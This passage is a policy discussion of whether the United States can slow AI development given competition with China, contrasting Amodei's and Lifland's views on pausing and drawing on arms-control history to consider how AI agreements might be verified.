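Barnett and colleagues treat competition between firms and rivalry between countries as a single pressure. The two overlap, since a government that fears economic decline is thinking partly of the same labour savings as firms. But a government may also want AI for weapons, espionage or cyberdefence. That motive would remain even if automation were heavily taxed or saved employers no money. So far it has mainly affected policy. Governments have funded little of the spending on AI, but they hesitate to restrain companies they regard as national assets.

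Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Four six-week delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead if China didn't slow down too.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws a different conclusion from the same gap. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing to it. Both men accept that a country can't slow down indefinitely on its own, but Lifland is more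 hopeful about persuading a rival and less confident in what engineers can achieve in a year or two.

The history of arms control gives some support to each. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them, then built a huge secret programme. The Americans could tolerate the risk of Soviet cheating because they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The two countries later limited and reduced their nuclear arsenals under treaties that let each inspect the other's missiles. Inspectors could find large data centres as easily as missile silos, but they would struggle much more to find a better training method, which can fit on a memory stick.
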